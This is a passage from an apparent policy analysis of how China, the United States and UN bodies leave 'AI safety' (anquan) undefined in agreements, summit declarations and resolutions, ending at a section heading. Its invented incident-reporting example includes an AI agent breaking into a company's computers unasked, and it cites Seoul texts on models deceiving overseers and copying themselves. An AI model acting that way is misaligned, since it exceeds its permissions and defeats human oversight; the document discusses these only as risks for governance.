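An undefined term leaves the scope of a promise unclear. Suppose China and the United States agree to "reduce AI safety risks". TC260 counts export restrictions as an *anquan* risk, so a Chinese diplomat could argue that the United States had promised to relax its chip controls, even though no American negotiator would have meant that.

An undefined term also lets each side report compliance by its own measure. Some evidence on this comes from human rights. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN standard for national human rights institutions. States normally reserve loose wording for whatever they find burdensome, so it is hard to tell whether the wording or the burden explains poor compliance. But a handful of practitioners drafted the Paris Principles in a couple of days in 1991,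 and governments adopted them two years later without watering them down.

Linos and Pegram compared 22 provisions across more than 100 institutions. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, they report that the probability that a country adopted a provision rose from 55 to 74 percent if the drafters had recommended it strongly ("shall"). For weak recommendations ("may"), it stayed the same or fell. Chile's minister defended an institution without the power to hear individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not make that power indispensable. Some authoritarian governments set up institutions with no more power than the text required. The result applies to "AI safety" only by analogy, because "may" marks an option and is not an undefined noun, but governments would have the same incentive to choose the reading that required the least of them.

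An undefined term also leaves inspectors with nothing to verify. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) divides compliance assessment into monitoring, which is collecting facts, and verification, which is deciding how those facts relate to the rule. Better monitoring doesn't help if the rule has no agreed meaning. Two governments can look at the same server logs, see that a model sent data to an outside computer at 3 a.m., and still disagree about whether this was a safety incident.

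Finally, each government can use the agreed words to justify its policy at home. Byers thinks this was a large part of what Britain wanted from the Security Council before the Iraq war, because polls showed that legality mattered to British voters. If an agreement endorsed "AI safety" without defining it, the CAC could accurately cite the agreement as international support for its content rules. An American official could just as accurately cite the same sentence to justify testing Chinese models for backdoors.

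### An illustration: which incidents must the two states report?

The following agreement is invented. Two states promise to report "serious AI safety incidents" to each other, and define none of the four words. Four things then happen:

- An AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers to finish a task, although nobody told it to.
- A foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a leading model.
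- A chatbot spreads political statements that are banned in the country where it operates. Nobody has tampered with it.
- Someone publishes a deepfake of a bank's chairman announcing insolvency, and customers rush to withdraw their money.

The table applies three meanings. The first is the narrow English meaning of "AI safety". The second is "AI security" in the sense of protection against deliberate attackers, including those who use AI as a weapon. The third is the broad Chinese meaning, drawn from both TC260's framework and the content standard.

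| Event | Narrow English meaning | AI security | Broad Chinese meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent breaks into a company | Report, as loss of control | No duty, because no person attacked anyone | Report, because version 3.0 lists unordered cyberattacks by agents |
| Foreign service steals weights | No duty, because the protection of weights is a separate field | Report | Report, because model theft is on the list |
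| Chatbot spreads banned statements | No duty | No duty | Report, as a threat to ideological security |
| Deepfake causes a bank run | Probably no duty, unless the panic becomes a catastrophe | Report, because someone used AI as a weapon | Report, as fake content and a threat to economic security |

None of the four events is reportable under all three meanings. If one state uses the narrow English meaning and the other the broad Chinese one, they agree only that the agent is reportable. If the English-speaking state instead takes the promise to be about security, they agree on the theft and the deepfake but not on the agent, which people worried about loss of control would most want to hear about.

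Some of these decisions are debatable. The company's own staff would certainly treat the agent's intrusion as a security breach, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies such behaviour despite its name. The deepfake would be a safety incident under the wider definition in the 2026 international report. The two states could also disagree about which incidents are "serious", because neither has promised to count bank customers or stolen files in the same way as the other.

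The broad meaning might not produce more reports, either, because a government can still be selective about what it reports. A broad reading also makes it easier to accuse the other side. A Chinese ministry would probably not notify Washington that a Chinese chatbot had praised a dissident, but it could more easily cite the promise in a complaint about an American chatbot that had done so.

The theft is awkward to report even if both states agree that it counts. If the thief worked for the other state, the victim would have to report the crime to the government that committed it and reveal how much it knew. Governments might stay silent in such a case even if the term were defined, and leaving it undefined would give them an excuse.

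The illustration resembles a real arrangement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for "AI incidents", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not define the term.

### "Information security" at the United Nations

China and Western governments have already argued at length over "information security", which in Chinese also contains the word *anquan* (信息安全, *xinxi anquan*). Western diplomats usually prefer "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. In Russian and Chinese diplomatic usage, "information security" also includes protection against harmful content.

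Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998. Its original draft resolution, circulated by the UN, asked governments to define "information weapon" and "information war" and to consider banning the most dangerous kinds. According to the Russian think tank PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, the United States and other mainly Western countries objected, "international legal regimes" was weakened to "international principles", and the resolution passed by consensus. The General Assembly instead invited states to submit their definitions of "basic notions related to information security".

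The UN asked for definitions at the start. Russia's answer a year later listed the use of information to undermine other states' political, economic and social systems among the main threats. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, shows how this idea was taken up in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group led by China and Russia. Its members defined the key concepts for themselves in a 2009 agreement, then tried to take those definitions back to the UN.

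In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct, annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (2011). The code doesn't define information security, but its pledges show how broadly it uses the term. States would cooperate to combat terrorists and criminals online and to curb information that undermines other countries' stability or "their spiritual and cultural environment". They would protect the supply chain, so that no state could use its technological advantages to threaten another's "political, economic and social security". People could seek and share information as long as they complied with national law. TC260's AI framework similarly combines attacks, content and supply chains.

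A revised draft followed in January 2015, with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as additional sponsors. McKune describes the main changes:

- The sponsors replaced the condition about national law with a reference to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but quoted mainly the part that lets states restrict expression.
- They demanded an equal role for all states in governing the internet.
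- They praised a UN group of government experts that was working on rules for state behaviour.
- They still did not mention privacy, although the General Assembly had just discussed it at length after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

The sponsors submitted the 2011 draft in Chinese, English and Russian, but Open Effect's *International code of conduct for information security*, a marked-up comparison, lists only Chinese and Russian as the original languages of the 2015 version.

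Critics still objected to the revision. In *UN code of conduct China-Russia*, a message to an internet governance mailing list, Kleinwächter (2015) saw no realistic chance that the UN would adopt it soon. He thought 90 percent of the text was controversial, starting with the term "information security", of which he wrote, "There is no definition." The General Assembly never adopted either draft.

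The code was still useful to its sponsors. McKune reports that China often cited it when other countries accused it of hacking, as though proposing the code proved good faith. This is an extreme case of how states use agreed wording at home and in diplomacy, because nobody outside the sponsoring group had agreed to the code.

Governments made more progress when they avoided the disputed term. In July 2015 the group of experts, which included Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on voluntary norms for the use of "information and communications technologies". Under these norms, states should not, for example, damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack each other's computer emergency response teams. But the next group failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. From 2019 the UN ran two rival processes, and both produced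 consensus reports in 2021.

Vocabulary was only part of the problem. Western governments rejected the code because they understood what "information security" included. *Governing Cyberspace through Constructive Ambiguity* (Cornish, 2015) traces the problem to a disagreement over state sovereignty. A definition would have recorded that disagreement without resolving it. Still, the experts' norms suggest that countries with incompatible concepts can agree on particular acts, although agreement took 17 years and the norms are voluntary.

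### "Strategic stability" in Beijing

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Xi and Trump agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments used these words in English but then described different things, so the difference cannot be due to translation.

In arms control, strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. The summit phrase was much broader. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, judged that it had as much to do with politics and economics as with the military balance, and noted that the White House had echoed Chinese wording. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization", but the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his briefing.

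China published its definition first. Xi listed four kinds of stability, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026): positive, with cooperation as the mainstay; healthy, with competition "within proper limits"; constant, with manageable differences; and lasting, with "expectable peace". Wang Yi, the foreign minister, repeated the list a day later with the words "This is how China understands it", in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He added what he called the bottom line, that both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués on which their relations rest and respect each other's political systems, "core interests" and right to development. He said Taiwan was the most important issue and affected the entire relationship.

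The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), uses the phrase but does not define it. It adds a condition missing from the Chinese texts, "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", and then turns to trade: two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. It does not mention Taiwan.

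Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity". In Washington, she writes, "strategic stability" often means reducing risk between rivals, while for Beijing it also includes respect for China's core interests. These meanings would conflict over an arms sale to Taiwan. According to Davenport, a package worth about $14 billion was awaiting Trump's signature at the time, and he was holding it back as "a very good negotiating chip". If he signed, China could say he had broken the agreement on strategic stability, and the White House could answer that its version did not mention Taiwan.

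Chinese commentators objected to the American condition. In Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* (2026), Wang Peng and Long Yushuai argued that "fairness" in American usage is an accusation about subsidies and trade surpluses, and that Trump's "reciprocity" means matching tariffs. "In major-power relations, words are never neutral," they wrote. They conceded that Washington's selective version might preserve a minimum common language for a while, but expected it to cause new misunderstandings. They also wanted Washington not to revise the meaning unilaterally, although Wang Yi had published his own definition without consulting Washington.

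The two governments revised the wording four months later, when Xi visited Washington in September. They settled on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which combines a Chinese demand with the American ones. Xi said that the two sides had "added new substance" to the vision, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). That seems to overstate the change, since "respect" is no better defined than "stability". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), still left "respect" out of its title.

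The two governments also made some practical progress. Xinhua reported plans for a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction, and the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In *Strategic stability, a new framework for China-U.S. relations*, a column Xinhua published in October, Benhami (2026) acknowledged that an expression alone may not change a relationship, and that decisions and consultation mechanisms have to follow it. The May phrase may have made these steps easier, but the two governments also had many commercial reasons to take them.

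### When ambiguity helps and when it fails

The main argument for ambiguity is that it lets parties reach an agreement sooner. Byers quotes the lawyer Richard Bilder, who thought that even an equivocal written agreement can set up institutions and limits for later talks, making a more genuine agreement easier to reach. If the parties wait, their positions may harden until they cannot agree on anything. Troitskiy, in *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, likewise argues that an unclear clause can help negotiators conclude an agreement. One of his cases, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, is discouraging because Russia launched a full invasion in 2022, though the ambiguity was hardly the only reason for that.

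Defining a term later may also favour one side. World Trade Organization members once agreed that countries may refuse patents on plants but must protect plant varieties, and promised to review the clause after four years. Byers thinks this arrangement helped the states that wanted plant patents, because the treaty as a whole promotes intellectual property. If governments left "AI safety" undefined and asked a cybersecurity body to work out the details, they would probably get a definition that suits cybersecurity.

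The stronger party can exploit unclear wording too. Pehar, a scholar of diplomatic ambiguity, sees strong evidence that ambiguity served as an instrument of power at the Rambouillet talks, which preceded NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999.

Critics of ambiguity point to the 1990s Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians. In the Brookings account, disputes over how to read the accords led to delays, renegotiation and broken commitments, and both sides lost trust. The article contrasts this with the 1978 framework for peace between Egypt and Israel, which specified a full Israeli withdrawal from Sinai in return for security provisions and led to a treaty the next year. A companion framework on the Palestinian question was never carried out. The comparison is suggestive, but it somewhat overstates the harm ambiguity does, because Sinai was an easier problem than Jerusalem and negotiators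 tend to be vague about the hardest problems.

The Iraq crisis is the clearest case of states having to act on an ambiguous text. In November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and warned of "serious consequences", but left out "all necessary means", the usual phrase for authorising force. It also agreed to meet to "consider" any further violation, which Britain took to require a discussion but not another decision. The United States and Britain invaded four months later and said that the Council had authorised them. France and Russia said it had not, and no court had jurisdiction to settle the matter.

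Byers thinks the members left the resolution ambiguous deliberately, so he doesn't regard it as simply a failure. In his view, opponents of the war hoped to delay it and to keep the general rules on the use of force out of a dispute they would lose. A French ambassador advised Washington not to seek a second resolution, because without a vote the legality would stay "hazy". But by March 2003 governments needed to know whether the invasion was lawful, and they could not determine that from the text.

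The effect of loose wording can depend on whether it is vague or general. Canfil calls a term vague if its boundaries are unclear and general if it covers a wide category. He recruited 450 specialists in national security law for a writing contest and had them advise a client on whether a treaty covered an imaginary technology. He varied the treaty's wording, the novelty of the technology, and whether the client was a government that wanted a permissive answer. Vague terms made the lawyers' interpretations diverge, while general ones made them converge, even when the technology was new and interests differed.

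His historical cases fit this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans chemical weapons in about 350 words, covered new weapons for five decades because governments kept reading it broadly. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to over 200 pages, and its members still had to amend it to cover Russia's novichok nerve agents. Giving advice in a contest is easier than complying with a treaty in a crisis, so the experiment can't prove that governments would behave as well as the lawyers did. It does suggest that a treaty can avoid vagueness without being detailed.

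The phrase "serious AI safety incident" is vague about what counts as "serious", and the Chinese term *anquan* makes it ambiguous as well. "Any case in which an AI system enters outside computers without permission" is general. It would cover the agent in the illustration however the two governments defined safety, as well as methods of intrusion nobody has thought of yet.

The precedents therefore support leaving a term undefined when governments only want to start talking. Two delegations can still discuss AI safety if one raises chip exports and the other raises runaway agents. A duty to report needs a definition, because an official may have only hours to decide whether an event counts. The evidence from Beijing doesn't yet show how well ambiguity lasts between these two governments, since "strategic stability" has not been through a serious crisis over Taiwan or anything else.

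## How multilateral texts use the word "safe"

Most international texts on AI commit governments to little more than further talks, so they can leave "safe" undefined without causing immediate trouble. Some also name particular dangers, and those passages are a better guide to what governments agree on than words like "safe". China and the United States have not signed all the same texts, since China did not sign the Seoul summit documents and the United States did not sign the Paris statement.

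### Four summits

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The three terms used to explain "safe" are also unclear. The declaration describes "frontier" AI more carefully, as highly capable models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

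The declaration also names fairly specific risks from such models, including "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its idea of safety therefore includes both accidents and attacks, as *anquan* does. China and the United States are both on its list of countries. A clause letting governments classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" probably made it easier for China to join. Under that clause, the CAC could classify political content as an AI risk and still be acting within the declaration.

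The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific wording of the four. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its three documents. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration and a statement about safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer text. None of the documents defines "safe" or "safety", but the ministers' text describes two severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit approval.

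The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds at which these risks become severe, with proposals ready before the next summit in France. Thresholds would have made "safe" testable even without a definition. The ministers recognised a duty to set up risk management frameworks, but only for models that are "commercially or publicly available". That wording excludes military systems without mentioning them, as well as models that companies keep for their own use.

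China signed none of the three Seoul documents, all of which the United States signed. The leaders' declaration would have been awkward for Beijing because it promises to "protect and promote democratic values" and builds on a G7 code of conduct. But the ministers' statement does neither, and China had no obvious objection to the risks it covers, since TC260 listed help with weapons and AI that copies itself as risks in version 1.0 of its framework four months later. My best reading of the texts is that China objected to the setting rather than the content, but no Chinese statement confirms this.

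HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that 64 signatories, including China, backed a statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement did not define any of these seven adjectives or mention the thresholds planned in Seoul. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

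The United States and Britain did not sign, though neither government publicly objected to the word "safe". Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate explanation, and that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Peter Kyle's renaming of the AI Safety Institute three days later was consistent with the complaint about national security. eNCA (2026) later summarised the American reason as a concern that regulation could hold back innovation.

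The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which both China and the United States endorsed, does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The governments called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognised the importance of security, but did not name any danger it should protect against. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found the text too generic to protect the public.

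The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that European delegations received about a week before the summit, has the same passage on security, so "safety" was not removed at the last minute. That draft had already been revised, however, and an earlier one may have included the word.

The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government still signed the declaration, which is easier to reconcile with his statement because the declaration requires nothing of anyone. According to eNCA, India had delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more signatures.

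Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* cites the sentence on "secure" AI as a sign that safety still played a part in New Delhi. That is a generous reading of the English sentence, which doesn't say "safe". A Chinese reader would hardly notice that the word was missing, since 安全 means both "safe" and "secure".

### Two General Assembly resolutions

Governments have come closest to a definition at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). For its purposes, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems are non-military ones with these qualities:

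- They are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive.
- They fully respect, promote and protect human rights and international law.
- They are "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible".

The definition covers all three words together, so a reader can't tell which qualities make a system safe and which make it secure. It also doesn't mention the likelihood of harm, which is the core of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of the qualities are matters of judgment, so a CAC official and an American civil servant could both call a system "ethical" and mean nearly opposite things.

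The resolution's list of risks includes discrimination, wider digital divides, invasions of privacy, damage to "information integrity", accidents and threats from malicious actors, but not biological weapons or loss of control. The American representative used stronger language when introducing the resolution, speaking of "existential challenges" and saying that people must govern the technology rather than be governed by it, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Governments also encouraged reporting of "artificial intelligence incidents", again without defining the term.

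Chinese is an official UN language, so the resolution has a Chinese version of equal standing. Its title has 安全、可靠和值得信赖, literally "safe [or secure], reliable and trustworthy". UN translators used "reliable" where the English has "secure", which avoids writing 安全 twice but leaves the Chinese title without a separate word for protection against attackers. The English version of Xi's Shanghai speech has the reverse swap.

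China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, followed on 1 July 2024 (UN General Assembly, 2024). Capacity-building means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need for AI. The resolution's definition is almost the same as the American one, but omits the last group of qualities. The omission of "privacy preserving" may not signal an objection to it, because the resolution reaffirms the March resolution by name and also omits "sustainable development oriented", which China does not oppose.

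The passage on risks shrank more noticeably. The American text lists the harms that badly designed or malicious AI could do, while the Chinese passage mentions only "potential risks and challenges". The Chinese text does mention racism and algorithmic bias further down.

The two countries backed each other's texts. The American draft had 55 sponsors, not including China, when the UN printed it on 11 March. It had 123 co-sponsors, including China, when it passed, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese text had more than 140 sponsors. ABC News reported American support for it but did not name the United States as a co-sponsor.

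Both resolutions passed by consensus, which in the General Assembly means that no member insisted on a vote. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because a government can let a text through without liking all of it, and neither resolution is binding. The United States still consulted more than 120 countries to secure consensus for its resolution.

China's resolution, which was about helping poor countries, calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States accepted that phrase, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used it against American policy on the day the resolution passed. He thanked the United States for its positive role, then criticized a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

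Both resolutions leave out military AI. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in *UN*, its statement on the March text, that words like "safe" should apply to military uses at least as much as to civilian ones. It also pointed out that there is no standard for telling the two apart when a system can serve both. The UN General Assembly later addressed military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. A bank's security team and a military hacking unit could use the same model to look for software flaws, and it is unclear which resolution would apply.

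### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up two bodies in August 2025 to continue this work. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

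The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for up to two days a year. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is the first of its seven topics, followed by capacity gaps. The resolution does not define the phrase. It recalls both 2024 resolutions, but their definitions differ slightly, and the American definition applies only "for the purpose of this resolution".

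Negotiators were much more careful about the military exclusion, which they tightened from draft to draft. In the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military" only described the earlier agreement on which the panel and the Dialogue are based. The next draft said that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use" of military AI, words that also appear in China's 2024 resolution. The final version extends the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, so assessing an AI system that selects targets would be outside the panel's mandate.

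The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries, still far more than attended the negotiations over wording at any of the summits.

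More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is probably the clearest evidence that the disagreement over priorities isn't simply between China and the West. Many governments without frontier AI developers worry more about being left out than about a model escaping control.

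UN secretary-general António Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities, ahead of red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). In his opening words, he asked governments to make AI "safer, fairer, more accessible and more ethical", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the UN Global Dialogue's mandate excludes them.

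Safety had its own session on the second day. The organisers paired it with the "interoperability and compatibility" of national approaches, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026). This suggests they expected countries to keep different rules and hoped to make those rules compatible. The American speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The EU asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

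The panel's first report was more concrete than the speeches. The panel found that the length of software task an AI agent can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harm. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

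After the Dialogue, the diplomats who chaired it described "four areas of emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first as AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity, and the second as persistent divides in infrastructure, data and skills.

### China's own texts

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out two weeks before Bletchley. It doesn't define *anquan*, but it names risks. It says countries should keep AI under human control, stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing it, and not use it to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a phrase TC260 later used in its framework. Unlike the UN resolutions, it covers military AI, and it asks major powers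 in particular to be prudent about it.

China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Safety is one of its 13 points, most of which concern development, infrastructure and cooperation. The plan calls for risk assessments, a widely recognised safety framework, and shared information and emergency responses when threats appear. It is more practical than the 2023 initiative and less specific about the dangers. Both documents state China's position and did not require other governments to sign.

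The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is different because states join it by treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela.

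SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Fudan University (2026) names seven that signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. Neither the United States nor any other Western power is a member.

Under its charter, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its approach as people-centred. Its aim is "safe, fair, and beneficial" development, according to Human Resources Online's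 *29 countries sign agreement in Shanghai to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relies on China's Foreign Ministry. These official summaries do not explain "safe" or name a risk.

Some experts at a Brookings dialogue in July called WAICO's launch more of "an optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and noted that it had few high-level signatories. WAICO was then a week old and had not settled its leadership, so that judgment may be premature. But China and the United States are unlikely to agree on what "safe" means in a body with no Western members.

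### Whether unequal access is a safety problem

WAICO is based partly on the idea that unequal access to AI is itself a safety governance issue. TC260 lists a widening "intelligence divide" among the risks of AI, and the 2023 initiative calls for equal rights to develop and use AI. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, presents WAICO as a way to strengthen the voice of the Global South, alongside the 5,000 training places that Xi promised.

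The first operative paragraph of the American resolution promises to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides", and the Chinese resolution opens with the same promise. The UN panel attributed the divide to a lack of access and also to a lack of influence over how AI develops, including a lack of skills and of the capacity to govern it.

The best argument for the claim is that some governments can't test the AI their countries import. A health ministry without computing power or trained staff has to rely on the developer of a diagnostic model, or on a foreign institute that may never have tried the model in the languages local patients speak. The ministers in Seoul accepted part of this when they wrote that testing must take cultural and linguistic diversity into account. The political argument is that governments that gain little from AI and have no say in the rules have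 less reason to enforce them, and a dangerous model can be misused from any country.

One reply is that wider access to a powerful model can also increase risk, because more people can misuse it. Such misuse was one of the main worries at Bletchley. Better testing in Laos makes everyone a little safer, but another copy of a model that helps with cyberattacks may not. A second reply is that training courses and data centres are development aid, and that counting them as safety work lets a government report progress on safety without having tested anything.

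Some foreigners are also suspicious of the argument that unequal access is a safety risk, because it serves China's interests. If unequal access is a safety risk, American export controls on chips are a cause of it. Washington is therefore unlikely to accept the argument, even if it is right, in a text that China could quote later.

The claim seems right about the capacity to test and supervise AI, but weak about chips and models themselves. The two 2024 resolutions put both kinds of capacity under "capacity-building", so a government that supports one kind has formally supported the other.

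### The texts compared

The table leaves out the Seoul leaders' declaration, which is less specific than the ministers' statement. "Not excluded" means the text has no exemption for military AI, even if nobody was thinking about weapons when writing it.

| Text | Definition of "safe" | Dangers named | Military AI | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's initiative (2023) | None | Terrorist and criminal misuse, foreign interference, loss of human control | Covered | Author | Not a party |
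| Bletchley (2023) | None | Misuse, problems of control, cyber and biological risks | Not excluded | Yes | Yes |
| US-led UN resolution (March 2024) | Joint definition with "secure" and "trustworthy" | Discrimination, privacy, accidents, malicious actors | Excluded | Co-sponsor | Lead sponsor |
| Seoul ministers (May 2024) | None | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Not excluded | No | Yes |
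| China-led UN resolution (July 2024) | Shorter joint definition | Bias, wider divides | Excluded | Lead sponsor | Supported it |
| Paris (2025) | None | Damage to information integrity | Not excluded | Yes | No |
| China's action plan (2025) | None | Misuse, in general terms | Not mentioned | Author | Not a party |
| UN panel and Dialogue (2025) | None | Digital divides | Excluded | No signatures | No signatures |
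| New Delhi (2026) | None, and the word is absent | None | Not excluded | Yes | Yes |
| WAICO (2026) | None in official summaries | None in official summaries | Not mentioned in official summaries | Yes | No |

Governments converged most on wording that required the least of them. Within about a year of the American resolution, "safe, secure and trustworthy" had appeared in the Seoul texts, China's resolution and the Paris statement. Governments could all accept the phrase because none of them had to change anything to comply. In New Delhi, China and the United States agreed on a text that names no danger and does not define safety or even use the word.

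Bletchley is the only text in the table that both China and the United States joined and that names loss of control or biological risks. The Seoul ministers described these dangers better, but China did not join their statement. One explanation for why the other texts both countries joined don't name these dangers is the size of the group, since a text for 87 countries has to suit many governments whose first concern is access. Size can't explain everything, because the United States helped write about models that deceive their overseers in Seoul, and its position had changed by New Delhi.

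The specific wording also depends least on translation. The UN will have another chance to use such wording in May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York and its co-chairs must seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments.

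## The US–China talks and their disputed words

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly since 2024, and they have made a few promises that an undefined word could undermine. Each publishes its own readout, so a reader has to compare the two to find out what they agreed. In some cases, only one side has described the supposed agreement.

### Geneva and Lima

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical staff, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, led by the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America. Neither delegation was well placed to answer the other's questions, since explaining how Chinese laboratories test for dangerous abilities required an engineer, and responding to Chinese objections to chip controls required someone with the authority to change them.

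The readouts differed accordingly. The American readout described an exchange about AI safety and risk management and said that the US side had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese readout also mentioned risks, but added a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The Americans presumably saw this as a trade complaint, but it was on topic for the Chinese government, whose standards committee, TC260, would soon list export controls as an AI *anquan* risk. The two governments held no second round of talks while Joe Biden was president.

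Biden and Xi made one commitment themselves, agreeing in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, which makes it unusually well documented for a US–China agreement on AI. The leaders didn't need to define safety or *anquan*, because they were only agreeing on who must make one specific decision.

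The Lima commitment is still limited. "Human control" could mean an officer who studies the evidence for an hour, or one who has ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software used to warn a president that an attack is under way. Neither government proposed a way to check that the other was complying.

### From Beijing to New York

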